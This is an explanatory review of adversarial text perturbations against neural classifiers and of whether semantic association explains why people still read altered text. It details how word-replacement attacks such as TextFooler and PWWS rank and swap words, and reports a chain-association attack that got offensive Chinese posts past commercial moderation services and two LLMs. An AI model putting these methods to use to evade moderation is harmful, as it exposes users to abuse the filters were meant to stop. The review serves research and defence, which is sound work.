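# Why people can read perturbed text that makes neural text models fail, and whether semantic association explains it

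## What is perturbed text, and how does it make a neural model fail?

Perturbed text is text that someone has altered slightly while trying to preserve its meaning for a reader. The alteration, or perturbation, may replace a word with a synonym or swap two letters. In everyday experience, readers get past such changes without much trouble. Deep neural networks (DNNs), which turn input into output through many layers of learned numerical weights, often change their answer. For example, a DNN that labelled a film review positive may label it negative after one word is replaced. Failures of this kind first drew wide attention in image recognition, from 2014 onwards. Work on text came later, and Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) still described it as a handful of papers in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

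### Tokens, embeddings and classifiers

A DNN computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the model, and it is often pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training places tokens that occur in similar contexts near one another, so neighbours in this space are related words, though not always synonyms. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that "fast" lies close to "slow" and "east" close to "west".

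A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews, or one of four subject areas for news stories. In textual entailment, the input is a pair of sentences, and the label indicates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Researchers usually treat that score as the model's confidence.

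The simplest kind of classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. For example, the words in "A superb cast lifts a dull plot" might have these invented weights: superb +1.5, cast +0.1, lifts +0.2, dull −1.0, plot −0.1, and zero for "a". The sum is +0.7, which is above zero, so the answer is "positive". A DNN is far more complicated, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it and can't be looked up in a table. But the simple classifier still shows how one word can decide the answer. Without "superb", the sum would be −0.8 and the answer would be "negative".

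### Changing words and changing letters

A word-level perturbation replaces whole words, usually with near-synonyms. Put "sterling" in the place of "superb" in the sentence above, and suppose that "sterling" is a rare word to which the toy classifier gives a weight of 0. The sum falls to −0.8 and the answer turns to "negative", though a reader sees the same opinion of the same film. Trained networks fail in much the same way. Ren and colleagues show a review of a television series that their classifier labelled positive until "tremendous" replaced "fantastic". In another review the swap of "funny" for "laughable" took the classifier from "positive" at 96.72% confidence to "negative" at 74.78%. ("Laughable" is hardly a neutral choice there, and how well such replacements preserve meaning is a matter of dispute.)

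A character-level perturbation changes letters inside words. Ren and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a classifier labelled the review "This film has a special place in my heart" negative after "place" was changed to "plcae" and "heart" to "herat". They left this method out of their comparison because a spell checker would undo it. Other character-level changes imitate typing slips by replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key, or copy common misspellings such as "acheive". Others use look-alike characters, such as a lower-case l in place of a capital I. Roth and colleagues observe that these tend to be either almost invisible or very obvious, depending on the font.

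The same misspelling can be an accident or the result of a deliberate search. Someone who types "herat" by accident is not targeting a particular classifier. A researcher running an adversarial search tries many changes on a particular model, called the target model, and keeps one that makes it answer wrongly. The changed text is called an adversarial example. Failure on accidental noise is evidence of how a model will handle the text it ordinarily receives, whereas a successful search shows only that a damaging change exists close to the original text, even if people would rarely make that change by chance.

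### The word-replacement search

Most word-level searches share a common design. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library for running them, divides each search into a goal (usually a wrong label), a set of constraints on which changes are acceptable, a transformation that proposes changes, and a method for choosing among them. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built the best-known example, TextFooler, for attackers who cannot see the model's internals. The attacker can submit a text and get back only a label and its confidence score, so anything else must be inferred from repeated queries.

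TextFooler begins by ranking the words of the text. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label drops:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

Here X is the text, F is the model's score for the correct label, and I(w) is the importance of the word w. If deleting w changes the model's answer, I(w) also includes the rise in the new label's score. In the toy sentence, deleting "superb" lowers the sum by 1.5, deleting "lifts" lowers it by 0.2, and deleting "cast" lowers it by 0.1, so "superb" ranks first. Function words such as "the" and "when" are excluded at this stage because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

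Next comes a list of near-synonyms for the word at the top. TextFooler takes up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original word. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. To avoid treating words like "fast" and "slow" as synonyms, Jin and colleagues use embeddings that other researchers had adjusted after training by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes merely related words apart.

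TextFooler then filters the list twice. First, it keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. Then it inserts each remaining candidate into the sentence, and a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the old and new sentences into embeddings. TextFooler discards the candidate if the two embeddings are too far apart. Without this second filter, the search replaced "expressive", in a remark about computer-animated faces, with "diction". With the filter, the replacement was "affective", which is odd but is an adjective like the original.

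In the last step, substitution, TextFooler submits the sentence with each surviving candidate to the target model. If one or more candidates change the answer, it keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and repeats the step with the next word in the ranking. If the list for "superb" also included "excellent", with an invented weight of +1.3, that substitution would give the toy classifier a sum of +0.5 and the answer would stay positive. The attack would still succeed, because it needs only one candidate that changes the answer.

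One adversarial example from Jin and colleagues starts from a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's output from negative to positive.

The ranking makes the attack much stronger. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random, a film-review classifier still got 68.3% of the texts right, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. Even the random version is harsher than ordinary noise, because it still chooses each replacement word by its effect on the model.

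PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is the method of Ren and colleagues and orders the words differently. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and may also swap a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another. For every word it first finds the synonym that does the most damage, and calls the resulting fall in the correct label's probability ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, the fall in that probability when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The priority of the i-th word is then

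H(i) = softmax(S)(i) × ΔP(i)

where softmax rescales the saliencies into positive shares that add up to 1. A word thus comes early if the model depends on it and a damaging synonym is available. TextFooler's ranking takes account of the first condition alone.

Both methods need confidence scores, but later searches do without them. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses only the model's predicted label. It looks for the smallest group of words that keeps the label the same when the other words change, and then replaces words in that group. In one fragment of a film review, "great" alone was not enough to keep the label the same, but "great" and "character" together were, which is a small example of how much a real network differs from a sum of separate word weights.

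### Two measures of robustness

Researchers report the outcome of a search in two main ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the search has done its work. Attack success rate is the share of texts the model first classified correctly for which the search finds a change that makes it err. If A is the accuracy on unchanged texts and B the accuracy under attack, then

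attack success rate = (A − B) / A

*SemRoDe* (2024) re-ran TextFooler on film reviews, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 13.8%. Dividing the drop of 72.2 points by the original 86.0 gives a success rate of 83.95%. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all test texts instead, which would make the success rate 72.2% for the same result.

Both measures also depend on how much freedom the search has, so low accuracy under attack reflects the search as well as the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write that results from earlier work could not be compared because the source of synonyms, the number of queries and the share of words open to change all varied. For short news items, they let the search change at most 30% of the words and consider at most 50 synonyms per word. They also required a sentence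 similarity of at least 0.84 and capped the number of queries. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) similarly attributes TextFooler's advantage over one earlier method to more lenient constraints.

### What the searches did to the models of 2019

BERT, the model named in the title of Jin and colleagues' paper, is a 2018 network with 110 million parameters that was then among the strongest available for classifying text. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each task separately and ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts per task. The success rates in the table are calculated from the two accuracies with the formula above.

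| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words replaced | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
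| Fake news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |

A short film review in this collection has about 20 words, so the search typically changed three or four of them. Random guessing would score about 50% on a two-label task such as this one. BERT held up better than the older networks in the same experiments, one of which fell from 89.2% to 0.0% on the long film reviews. When Li and colleagues repeated the news task under their tighter limits, BERT fell from 94.5% to 19.1%, a somewhat smaller but still large drop.

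PWWS appeared in the same year. Ren and colleagues state that it cut the accuracy of DNN classifiers by up to 84.03%, but the largest drop in their results table is 82.86 percentage points, from 84.86% to 2.00%. That drop was on long film reviews, where PWWS replaced only 3.38% of the words. Replacing words with random synonyms until the answer changed or the words ran out lowered the same network's accuracy only to 37.79% and took far more replacements. PWWS lowered accuracy less on tasks with more labels, from 90.56% to 56.72% for a similar network on news topics and from 92.00% to 53.00% for another network on questions in ten categories.

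These results were measured on the models of their time. Models have since changed more than the method has, and TextFooler is still used as a test. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that process networks of linked texts, uses it as its main test with subtle word changes. Limited to 100 queries per text, Liang and colleagues changed 47.5% of BERT's correct answers on short film reviews, and 32.1% of those of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small for the newer large language models.

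If "sterling" replaces "superb" in "a superb cast lifts a dull plot", a reader still understands the opinion the writer meant to convey, but the classifier reverses its output. How does the reader get the same meaning from the replacement word, and what does the model lack?

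## What does the semantic-association explanation claim?

A reader who sees "sterling" in the film review may think of "superb", or may just know what "sterling" means. Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, favour the idea that one word brings the other to mind. This is called semantic association. The term usually applies to words related in meaning, but they extend it to words that sound or look alike. Most of their paper is about an attack on Chinese text classifiers. They spend about a page on the explanation and ran no separate experiment to test it, but theirs is the fullest statement of the idea.

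### Two kinds of distance

Huang and Chen start from associationism, the view in psychology that thinking, learning and memory rest mainly on links between ideas. They take three laws of association from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Similarity links things that are alike, so the thought of one triggers the thought of the other. Contiguity links things that occur close together in time or space, and causality links causes to their effects.

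Huang and Chen then distinguish two distances between words. Two words are close in human cognition when one readily brings the other to mind, and close in meaning when they mean nearly the same thing. Huang and Chen believe that some pairs are close in cognition but far apart in meaning, and that perturbations exploit this mismatch because readers easily connect the two words and models do not. They class misspellings as visual similarity and synonym swaps as similarity in meaning. They do not quantify cognitive distance, so the mismatch remains a conjecture.

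This account fits synonyms badly. "Superb" and "sterling" may be close in the mind, but they are also close in meaning, so there is no mismatch between association and meaning to exploit. TextFooler, which greatly reduced BERT's accuracy in 2019 by substituting near-synonyms, even has filters that require the substitutes to be close in meaning. The account fits misspellings and sound-alikes much better.

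Hume's laws also contribute less than they seem to. Huang and Chen drop contiguity because it is hard to build into an attack, yet embeddings reflect shared contexts, so contiguity is arguably the law they follow most closely. Huang and Chen also classify links such as the one between a Chinese character and its pronunciation in Latin letters as causal, because the letters cause a reader to think of the character. In that loose sense, every successful association would be causal.

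### From "naive" to "take clothes"

Huang and Chen extend earlier work by adding chains, in which one association leads to another. Their main example begins with 幼稚 (*yòuzhì*), the Chinese word for "naive", which expresses disapproval in a review. The replacement is 拿衣服 (*ná yī fú*), an everyday phrase meaning "take clothes". The only link between the two is the English word "naive", which sounds roughly like *ná yī fú*. A reader therefore needs some English, which the paper assumes many Chinese internet users have.

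Suppose a review complains that a plot is "too take-clothes". The classifier receives tokens related to taking and clothing, neither of which conveys an opinion, so it loses its evidence for the label "negative". Huang and Chen expect each further link in a chain to widen the mismatch between the two distances. They also try to keep chains short for the reader's sake, so they accept that extra links make the text harder for people too.

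Huang and Chen compare a reader's first encounter with the phrase to a cloze test, in which people fill in missing words. The reader sets the strange phrase aside, uses the rest of the sentence to guess what the writer intended, and then confirms the guess through its association with the original word. They add that guessing is easier here than in an ordinary cloze test because few topics attract censorship, mostly crime, pornography and swearing.

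The confirming step is impossible if taken literally, because the reader has no original word to check against. But the reader can compare the guess with the phrase on the page. "Naive" fits the gap in the sentence and sounds like *ná yī fú*, so the guess is probably right. On this reading, context suggests the word and association checks it, so the explanation depends heavily on context. The remark about censored topics concerns the reader's expectations and has little to do with links between words.

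### Other accounts of the reader's advantage

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) had already drawn a similar contrast between readers and models in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Many models of that time had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same embedding, so one misplaced letter could keep a model from using what it had learned about a word. They write that people can generally decipher the intended word, whereas the models fail to capture the similarity between word forms.

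This explanation is more specific than the mismatch of distances, because it identifies the missing link and where the model loses it. But it can't explain every failure. Gao and colleagues also attacked a network that reads single characters and so has no unknown words. Its accuracy still fell by 48% on average over eight datasets, compared with 68% for a network that reads whole words.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. Their account of how readers understand such spellings centres on sound. Drawing on earlier research on reading, they hypothesise that a reader who sees someone described as "a republikan" recognises "republican" from the similar sound and the surrounding sentence. They also warn that a small change in spelling can destroy the meaning, as when "dumb" becomes "dub", so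 similarity alone is not enough.

Li, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation*, credit people's "powerful cognitive and perceptual capabilities" with keeping the meaning of disguised Chinese words intact, but don't explain how these capabilities work. Their defence gives a classifier a map of characters that sound or look alike, including pairs linked only through a third character. Such indirect links were therefore already used in defence, and Huang and Chen claim novelty for using them in an attack.

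Peng, Liu and Wang (2024), in *Genshin*, attribute people's ability to read altered text to redundancy and do not mention association. They say language carries more information than the message needs, so the message survives some damage. They think smaller models fail because altered spellings break up into tokens that were rare or absent in the models' training data. Their system has an LLM restore an altered text before a smaller model classifies it.

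One experiment by Peng and colleagues helps to separate context from links between words, although it tested GPT-3.5 rather than human readers. They randomly changed about 15% of the characters or words in short texts until a classifier failed, then asked GPT-3.5 to restore the original. On one set of film reviews, restoration regained 94% of the classifier's lost accuracy after changes to characters but only 40% after changes to whole words. A misspelled word keeps most of its letters, whereas a randomly chosen word has no systematic link to the one it replaced, so only context can help to recover the original. Context was also necessary for correcting misspellings. When the sentences were strings of random words, GPT-3.5 recovered almost nothing after changes to characters.

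Two other works explain the difference between human readers and models in other ways. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, argue that models give substantial weight to features of a text that readers barely notice, such as a rare word or an unusual style. Such a model would need to ignore those features, and further associations would not obviously help it. The description of *Perturber*, a software service for altering text, emphasizes the mismatch between the text people see and the tokens models receive (*perturber*, 2026). In its clearest example, an invisible character is inserted into a word. People still see the original word, so they don't need semantic association to read it.

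### The attack and the human test

Huang and Chen tested their chains on customer reviews from Meituan, a takeaway platform, on Amazon reviews, and on offensive posts from social media. They trained four classifiers themselves (they mention five but name four), ranging from fastText, a simple and fast model, to BERT. They also attacked two commercial moderation services and two LLMs of the time, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after the attack. For offensive text, accuracy is measured only on the offensive posts.

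| Model or service | Meituan reviews | Amazon reviews | Offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 85.8% → 18.4% | 89.8% → 32.7% | 82.6% → 49.6% |
| TextCNN | 88.5% → 22.7% | 90.0% → 33.5% | 85.3% → 44.8% |
| BiLSTM | 89.4% → 27.9% | 93.6% → 38.1% | 71.2% → 42.5% |
| BERT | 93.4% → 32.8% | 94.4% → 53.2% | 85.8% → 32.8% |
| Baidu moderation | not tested | not tested | 96.4% → 25.2% |
| Alibaba moderation | not tested | not tested | 89.8% → 36.6% |
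| ERNIE Bot | 89.2% → 57.7% | 86.3% → 50.6% | 93.1% → 86.4% |
| Tongyi Qianwen | 84.7% → 66.5% | 86.8% → 62.1% | 92.2% → 82.7% |

The figures for the two LLMs are not comparable with the rest. The chain attack relies on confidence scores, which the LLMs did not readily supply, so Huang and Chen tested them on texts that had worked against a local classifier. A search aimed at the LLMs might have lowered their accuracy more. The LLMs lost little accuracy on offensive posts, and the paper suggests that the rest of such a post is offensive enough for them to classify it correctly. If so, context helped the LLMs as it is supposed to help readers.

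The paper compares the chain attack with two earlier Chinese attacks, GreedyAttack and WordChange. On offensive posts, BERT's accuracy was 32.8% after the chain attack, 76.8% after GreedyAttack and 72.4% after WordChange. But GreedyAttack was nearly as effective against fastText on Amazon reviews, where accuracy was 34.6% after GreedyAttack and 32.7% after the chain attack. The three attacks use different searches and allow different replacements, and the paper does not report results by chain length. The comparison therefore shows that the chain attack as a whole is stronger, but can't show that the chains are the reason.

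The evidence on readers is much more limited. Three annotators each tried to restore 50 perturbed sentences per dataset. Huang and Chen scored the results by Word Mover's Distance, the total distance the words of one text would have to move in the embedding space to match those of another, where 0 is a perfect match. Restoration reduced the average distance from the original by about 65% for the chain attack (0.507 to 0.179), 84% for WordChange (0.528 to 0.084) and 69% for GreedyAttack (0.526 to 0.163).

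The annotators clearly restored a good deal of the text, but the attack that was hardest for the models was also hardest for the annotators. Huang and Chen acknowledge this and call it a justified trade-off. Readers can't tell from the average distance how many sentences the annotators got exactly right, or whether they would have labelled the reviews correctly. The experiment also had no control with unaltered sentences. An earlier restoration experiment, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), included one and found that people make copying errors even when the sentences are unaltered. Nobody asked the annotators how they reached their answers or tested this.

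### The two defences

Huang and Chen then tried to protect the classifiers of offensive text in two ways. In the first, adversarial training, they replaced part of the offensive training data with perturbed versions and retrained the models. Accuracy on perturbed posts rose once 10% of the offensive training texts were perturbed and kept rising with larger shares. Accuracy on unaltered text also improved, which Huang and Chen call strange because earlier work had found a trade-off between the two. Adversarial training gives a model only correctly labeled examples, from which it might learn that two words are associated or merely that odd phrases tend to be offensive.

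The other defence supplies the links directly. The attack draws its replacement words from a graph in which each connection stands for one association, and the defence follows the same graph in reverse. When a token is missing from the normal vocabulary but present in the graph, the defence replaces it with an ordinary word connected to it. This raised accuracy on perturbed posts by 37.8 (fastText) to 57.0 (Baidu's service) percentage points. Accuracy on all unaltered text changed by no more than 1.3 points.

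This test favours the defence, because attacker and defender share one graph, which always contains the right answer. A reader has no such guarantee, and neither would a moderation service facing newly invented disguises. The gains also look too large to come from recovery alone. Adding them to the accuracies under attack in the table gives BiLSTM 86.2% on repaired posts, compared with 71.2% on the originals, and the other three local classifiers also score higher on repaired posts than on the originals. Perhaps many of the original posts already contained disguised words, which the defence translated too, or perhaps the repair inserts offensive words that were never there.

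### Four separate claims

None of these works sets out the whole explanation as a list of claims. Even the idea that DNNs lack association is mostly implicit in Huang and Chen, who speak of a gap between humans and machines in reading comprehension. Put together, the explanation comes to this:

1. Readers tolerate the changes, in the sense that they still understand what the writer meant.
2. They do so by connecting each replacement word with the original word.
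3. DNNs lack that connection, and fail for that reason.
4. Supplying the connection would make DNNs robust.

Each of these claims can be true without the next. Readers might tolerate perturbed text because the context makes the message obvious, whatever the replacement word is. They might connect the words, and DNNs might connect them too but fail because they give one word too much weight, as Jiang and colleagues claim. An association graph might help a classifier even if people read quite differently, so the success of the graph defence is weak evidence about readers.

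The attack results address only part of the third claim. They show that classifiers fail when a chain of associations separates two expressions, but not whether the classifier has no representation of the link or has one and fails to use it. Finding out would require examining the model's internals or testing whether it can name the original word when asked.

### Three meanings of "association"

The second claim is also ambiguous. "Connecting the replacement with the original" sounds like comparing two words, which is what a researcher with both texts does. But a reader normally never sees the original, so someone who reads "a sterling cast" in the review only has to understand a sentence with an uncommon adjective and has no perturbation to overcome.

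Association may mean only that the reader understands the replacement word. The reader knows that "sterling" is a term of praise and understands the sentence as if the critic had chosen that word, without needing to reconstruct the original, "superb." People probably handle most good synonyms this way, using their knowledge of the language.

Association can also mean retrieving the original word. Someone who reads "a special place in my herat" has to get from "herat" to "heart", because the sentence is about the heart and Herat is a city in Afghanistan. The "take clothes" example works the same way, but in more steps. In both cases the replacement has either no meaning or the wrong one, and the reader recovers the intended word through a link of sound, shape or translation. The explanation is most plausible for cases like these.

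The reader may instead infer the message from context. If a smudge covered the adjective in "a ... cast lifts a dull plot", most people would still gather that the critic liked the cast. They could do this without recovering "superb" or knowing "sterling". The guessing process that Huang and Chen describe combines this kind of inference with retrieval, and their experiment does not separate the two.

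The usual tests tend to make these meanings even harder to tell apart. A restoration task gives full marks only for the original wording, so a reader who understands "sterling" but leaves it in place loses points. A labelling task is too lenient, because a reader can reach "positive" by any of the three routes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), participants saw the original next to each perturbed text and judged whether the meaning was the same. Seeing the original can make even "take clothes" for "naive" seem easy to follow.

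## How well do people cope with perturbed text when it is measured?

The explanation assumes that readers still understand perturbed text. Researchers have tested this by measuring whether readers notice a change, how fast they read, whether they give the text the same label as before, and whether they judge its meaning to be the same. These measures are easy to confuse, but noticing a change is different from understanding the text, since a reader can spot a typo and still understand the sentence, or miss a swapped word and misunderstand it.

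The papers that introduced the word-replacement attacks tested very few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists two participants for TextFooler and six for PWWS. Later, larger studies produced results much less favourable to the attacks. Separate research on misspellings gives more support to the claim that people can read perturbed text.

### Altered spelling

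People can read words with jumbled letters, but it slows them down. Rayner and colleagues showed this in 2006 by tracking people's eye movements as they read sentences with some letters moved. Readers slowed most when the displaced letters came at the start of a word and least when they came in the middle. "Herat" for "heart" should therefore slow a reader less than "ehart" would. An untimed test will not show this slowdown.

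In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues measured accuracy rather than speed. Each character in a sentence had a set probability of being replaced by one that looks similar. The mildest version only added an accent or similar mark to a letter. A harder version used other forms of the same letter from Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, and the hardest used characters whose images resembled the original. Six university employees and students with native or near-native English tried to restore the original sentences.

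Accents made almost no difference. The annotators restored 75% of the accented sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, and their mistakes on unaltered text were mostly misspellings and wrong quotation marks. Even when the program altered characters with 80% probability, they averaged at least 93% of characters correct in every version. The hardest version caused more errors, partly because it could turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b", and partly because it also altered numbers.

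When 93% of characters are correct, the share of words that are fully correct can be lower. If the errors were spread evenly, a five-letter word would have no errors about 70% of the time (0.93 to the fifth power). The errors were probably concentrated in a few difficult words and numbers, so the true share of correct words is likely to be higher.

Neural models lost up to 82% of their performance on text altered by the same program. The contrast with people is very large, but nobody measured the two on the same task. People restored the original text, while the models did tasks such as labelling parts of speech or recognising toxic comments. Eger and colleagues chose restoration for people because labelling parts of speech would have required trained annotators.

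In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice typos. They put up to five typos into sentences from film reviews, placing them in the words that most influenced BERT's answer, in those that least influenced it, or at random. Ten people looked at 100 sentences for three seconds each and reported any typos they saw. The last two columns of the table give the average number of sentences in which they noticed a typo. Without typos, BERT's accuracy was 92.9%.

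| Position of the typos | BERT's accuracy, one typo | BERT's accuracy, five typos | Typo noticed, one typo | Typo noticed, five typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | 69.0% | 53.6% | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Random words | 86.1% | 60.8% | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| Least influential words | 91.7% | 87.2% | 19.8 | 41.3 |

People were worst at noticing the typos that harmed BERT most. Sun and colleagues suggest that the words with the least influence on BERT are often very common ones, where a mistake stands out. One of their examples begins "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which looks odd to a reader but didn't change BERT's answer.

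The low counts don't prove that people tolerate typos. Someone who reports nothing may have read the intended word without effort, or may not have reached that part of the sentence in three seconds. The experiment included no questions about what the sentences meant, so we can't tell these cases apart.

Spelling changes can also turn one word into another, so Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adopt a rule from earlier work that forbids changes that create new English words. They still prefer spelling changes to word replacements because replacements often change the meaning. They cite an earlier attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its adversarial examples changed the meaning of the original text.

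### Do the replacements preserve the meaning?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether adversarial changes to film and business reviews preserved the meaning. The changes came from TextFooler, run on BERT, and an older method called GeneticAttack, run on an older network. People saw the original and altered passages and rated their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set as the minimum for a valid example.

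Some of the changes plainly alter the meaning of the text. One review praised a film's makers for delivering a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switched its label from positive to negative, which is reasonable because "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms.

A grammar checker also detected 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. This figure comes from software, not readers, and grammatical errors don't necessarily change the meaning. "A grates, lanky flick" is bad English, but most people can tell that the critic disliked the film. Still, the reader has to cope with both an unexpected word and an ungrammatical sentence.

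Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher verdict in *BERT is Robust!*. They tested four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, and BERT-Attack and BAE, which both use BERT to suggest words that fit the gap. For each attack, online workers in the United States and Britain judged 100 pairs of original and replacement words without context and another 100 within a short stretch of the surrounding text. They rated whether each replacement preserved the meaning on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". With the surrounding text visible, only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, and the percentages for the other attacks were lower.

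The best-known figure from this work, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, is an estimate built on those ratings. Nobody rated the complete texts. Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and estimate the share of valid texts as

P(valid text) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words and q is the share of replacements that raters accept. With q at 24%, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over all the texts, this gives about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

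The multiplication assumes that good and bad replacements occur independently of each other. If good ones tend to occur in the same texts, the estimate is too low. If they all fell in the same texts, about 24% of TextFooler's examples would be valid however many words it changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high, because readers are less willing to accept several changes together than each one alone. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The ratings are stronger evidence than the estimate.

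Ratings also depend on how researchers ask the question. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two passages "similar" just because most of the words are the same. When Hauser and colleagues ran a trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that a replacement word doesn't preserve the meaning just because it fits the same sentence.

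*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) offers a reason for the poor ratings. Many words have several senses, and WordNet lists synonyms for each sense separately, but PWWS pools them all. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" matches the sense of "recommend", whereas "urge" belongs to another sense and doesn't fit. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news items. They found that 20.2% were synonyms for the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms for a wrong sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

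This check used software to identify the sense of each original word and WordNet to identify its synonyms, with no human raters, so the result depends on both tools. A reader may accept a word that WordNet lists under another sense. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, a 2025 paper on choosing replacement words, gives two examples in which most survey respondents preferred the software's replacement to the listed answer (90.9% in one and 86.4% in the other). Two hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that a word can suit readers without being on an approved list.

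*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a more recent human evaluation, which also had poor results. Raters judged that 7% of the altered texts in the research team's competition entry preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The entry isn't typical, because it scored lowest and nearly all the rated texts targeted a model specially trained to resist attacks. The team partly blames its method of choosing replacements, which selected words that fit the context, whether or not they meant the same thing as the originals.

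### The same label, a different meaning

People do much better when they only have to label the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults and showed them film and business reviews altered by nine attacks, mixed with unaltered ones. Participants chose the correct label, positive or negative, for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

The paper's summary cites as evidence that the changes altered people's understanding the finding that participants would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, the difference from unaltered text was not statistically significant.

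The next table compares these labels with the ratings from Hauser and colleagues for the four attacks that both teams studied. The last column gives the estimate from the formula above.

| Attack | Texts that people labelled correctly | Replacements rated above "somewhat agree" | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
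| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 3% | about 1% |

Both measures rank the attacks in the same order, so they seem to capture something in common, but their levels are very different. With TextFooler, nearly all readers still give the original label, although most of its replacements fail the test of meaning. The two teams used partly different texts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. It is easier to preserve whether a review is favourable than to preserve everything it says.

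Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. A reviewer wrote that it "boggles the mind" how famous actors could take part in "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen. When TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), human raters gave the original review an average of 1.9 and the altered one 1.0.

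Readers still labelled the altered review negative, and even rated it slightly more negative than the original. But "neatest" means nearly the opposite of "dullest", so the swap changed the meaning of the phrase. The readers had the rest of a long review to go on, and some may have taken "neatest" as sarcasm in that context. Since the two words aren't synonyms, this result shouldn't be counted as evidence that people tolerate synonym swaps.

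That study mainly tested whether people could make better adversarial examples than software. Forty-three online workers replaced single words in 170 film reviews, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. They could see the classifier's output after each attempt. They changed its prediction in 48.8% of cases, but other people judged that only 58% of the successful examples kept the original sentiment. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successes kept the sentiment.

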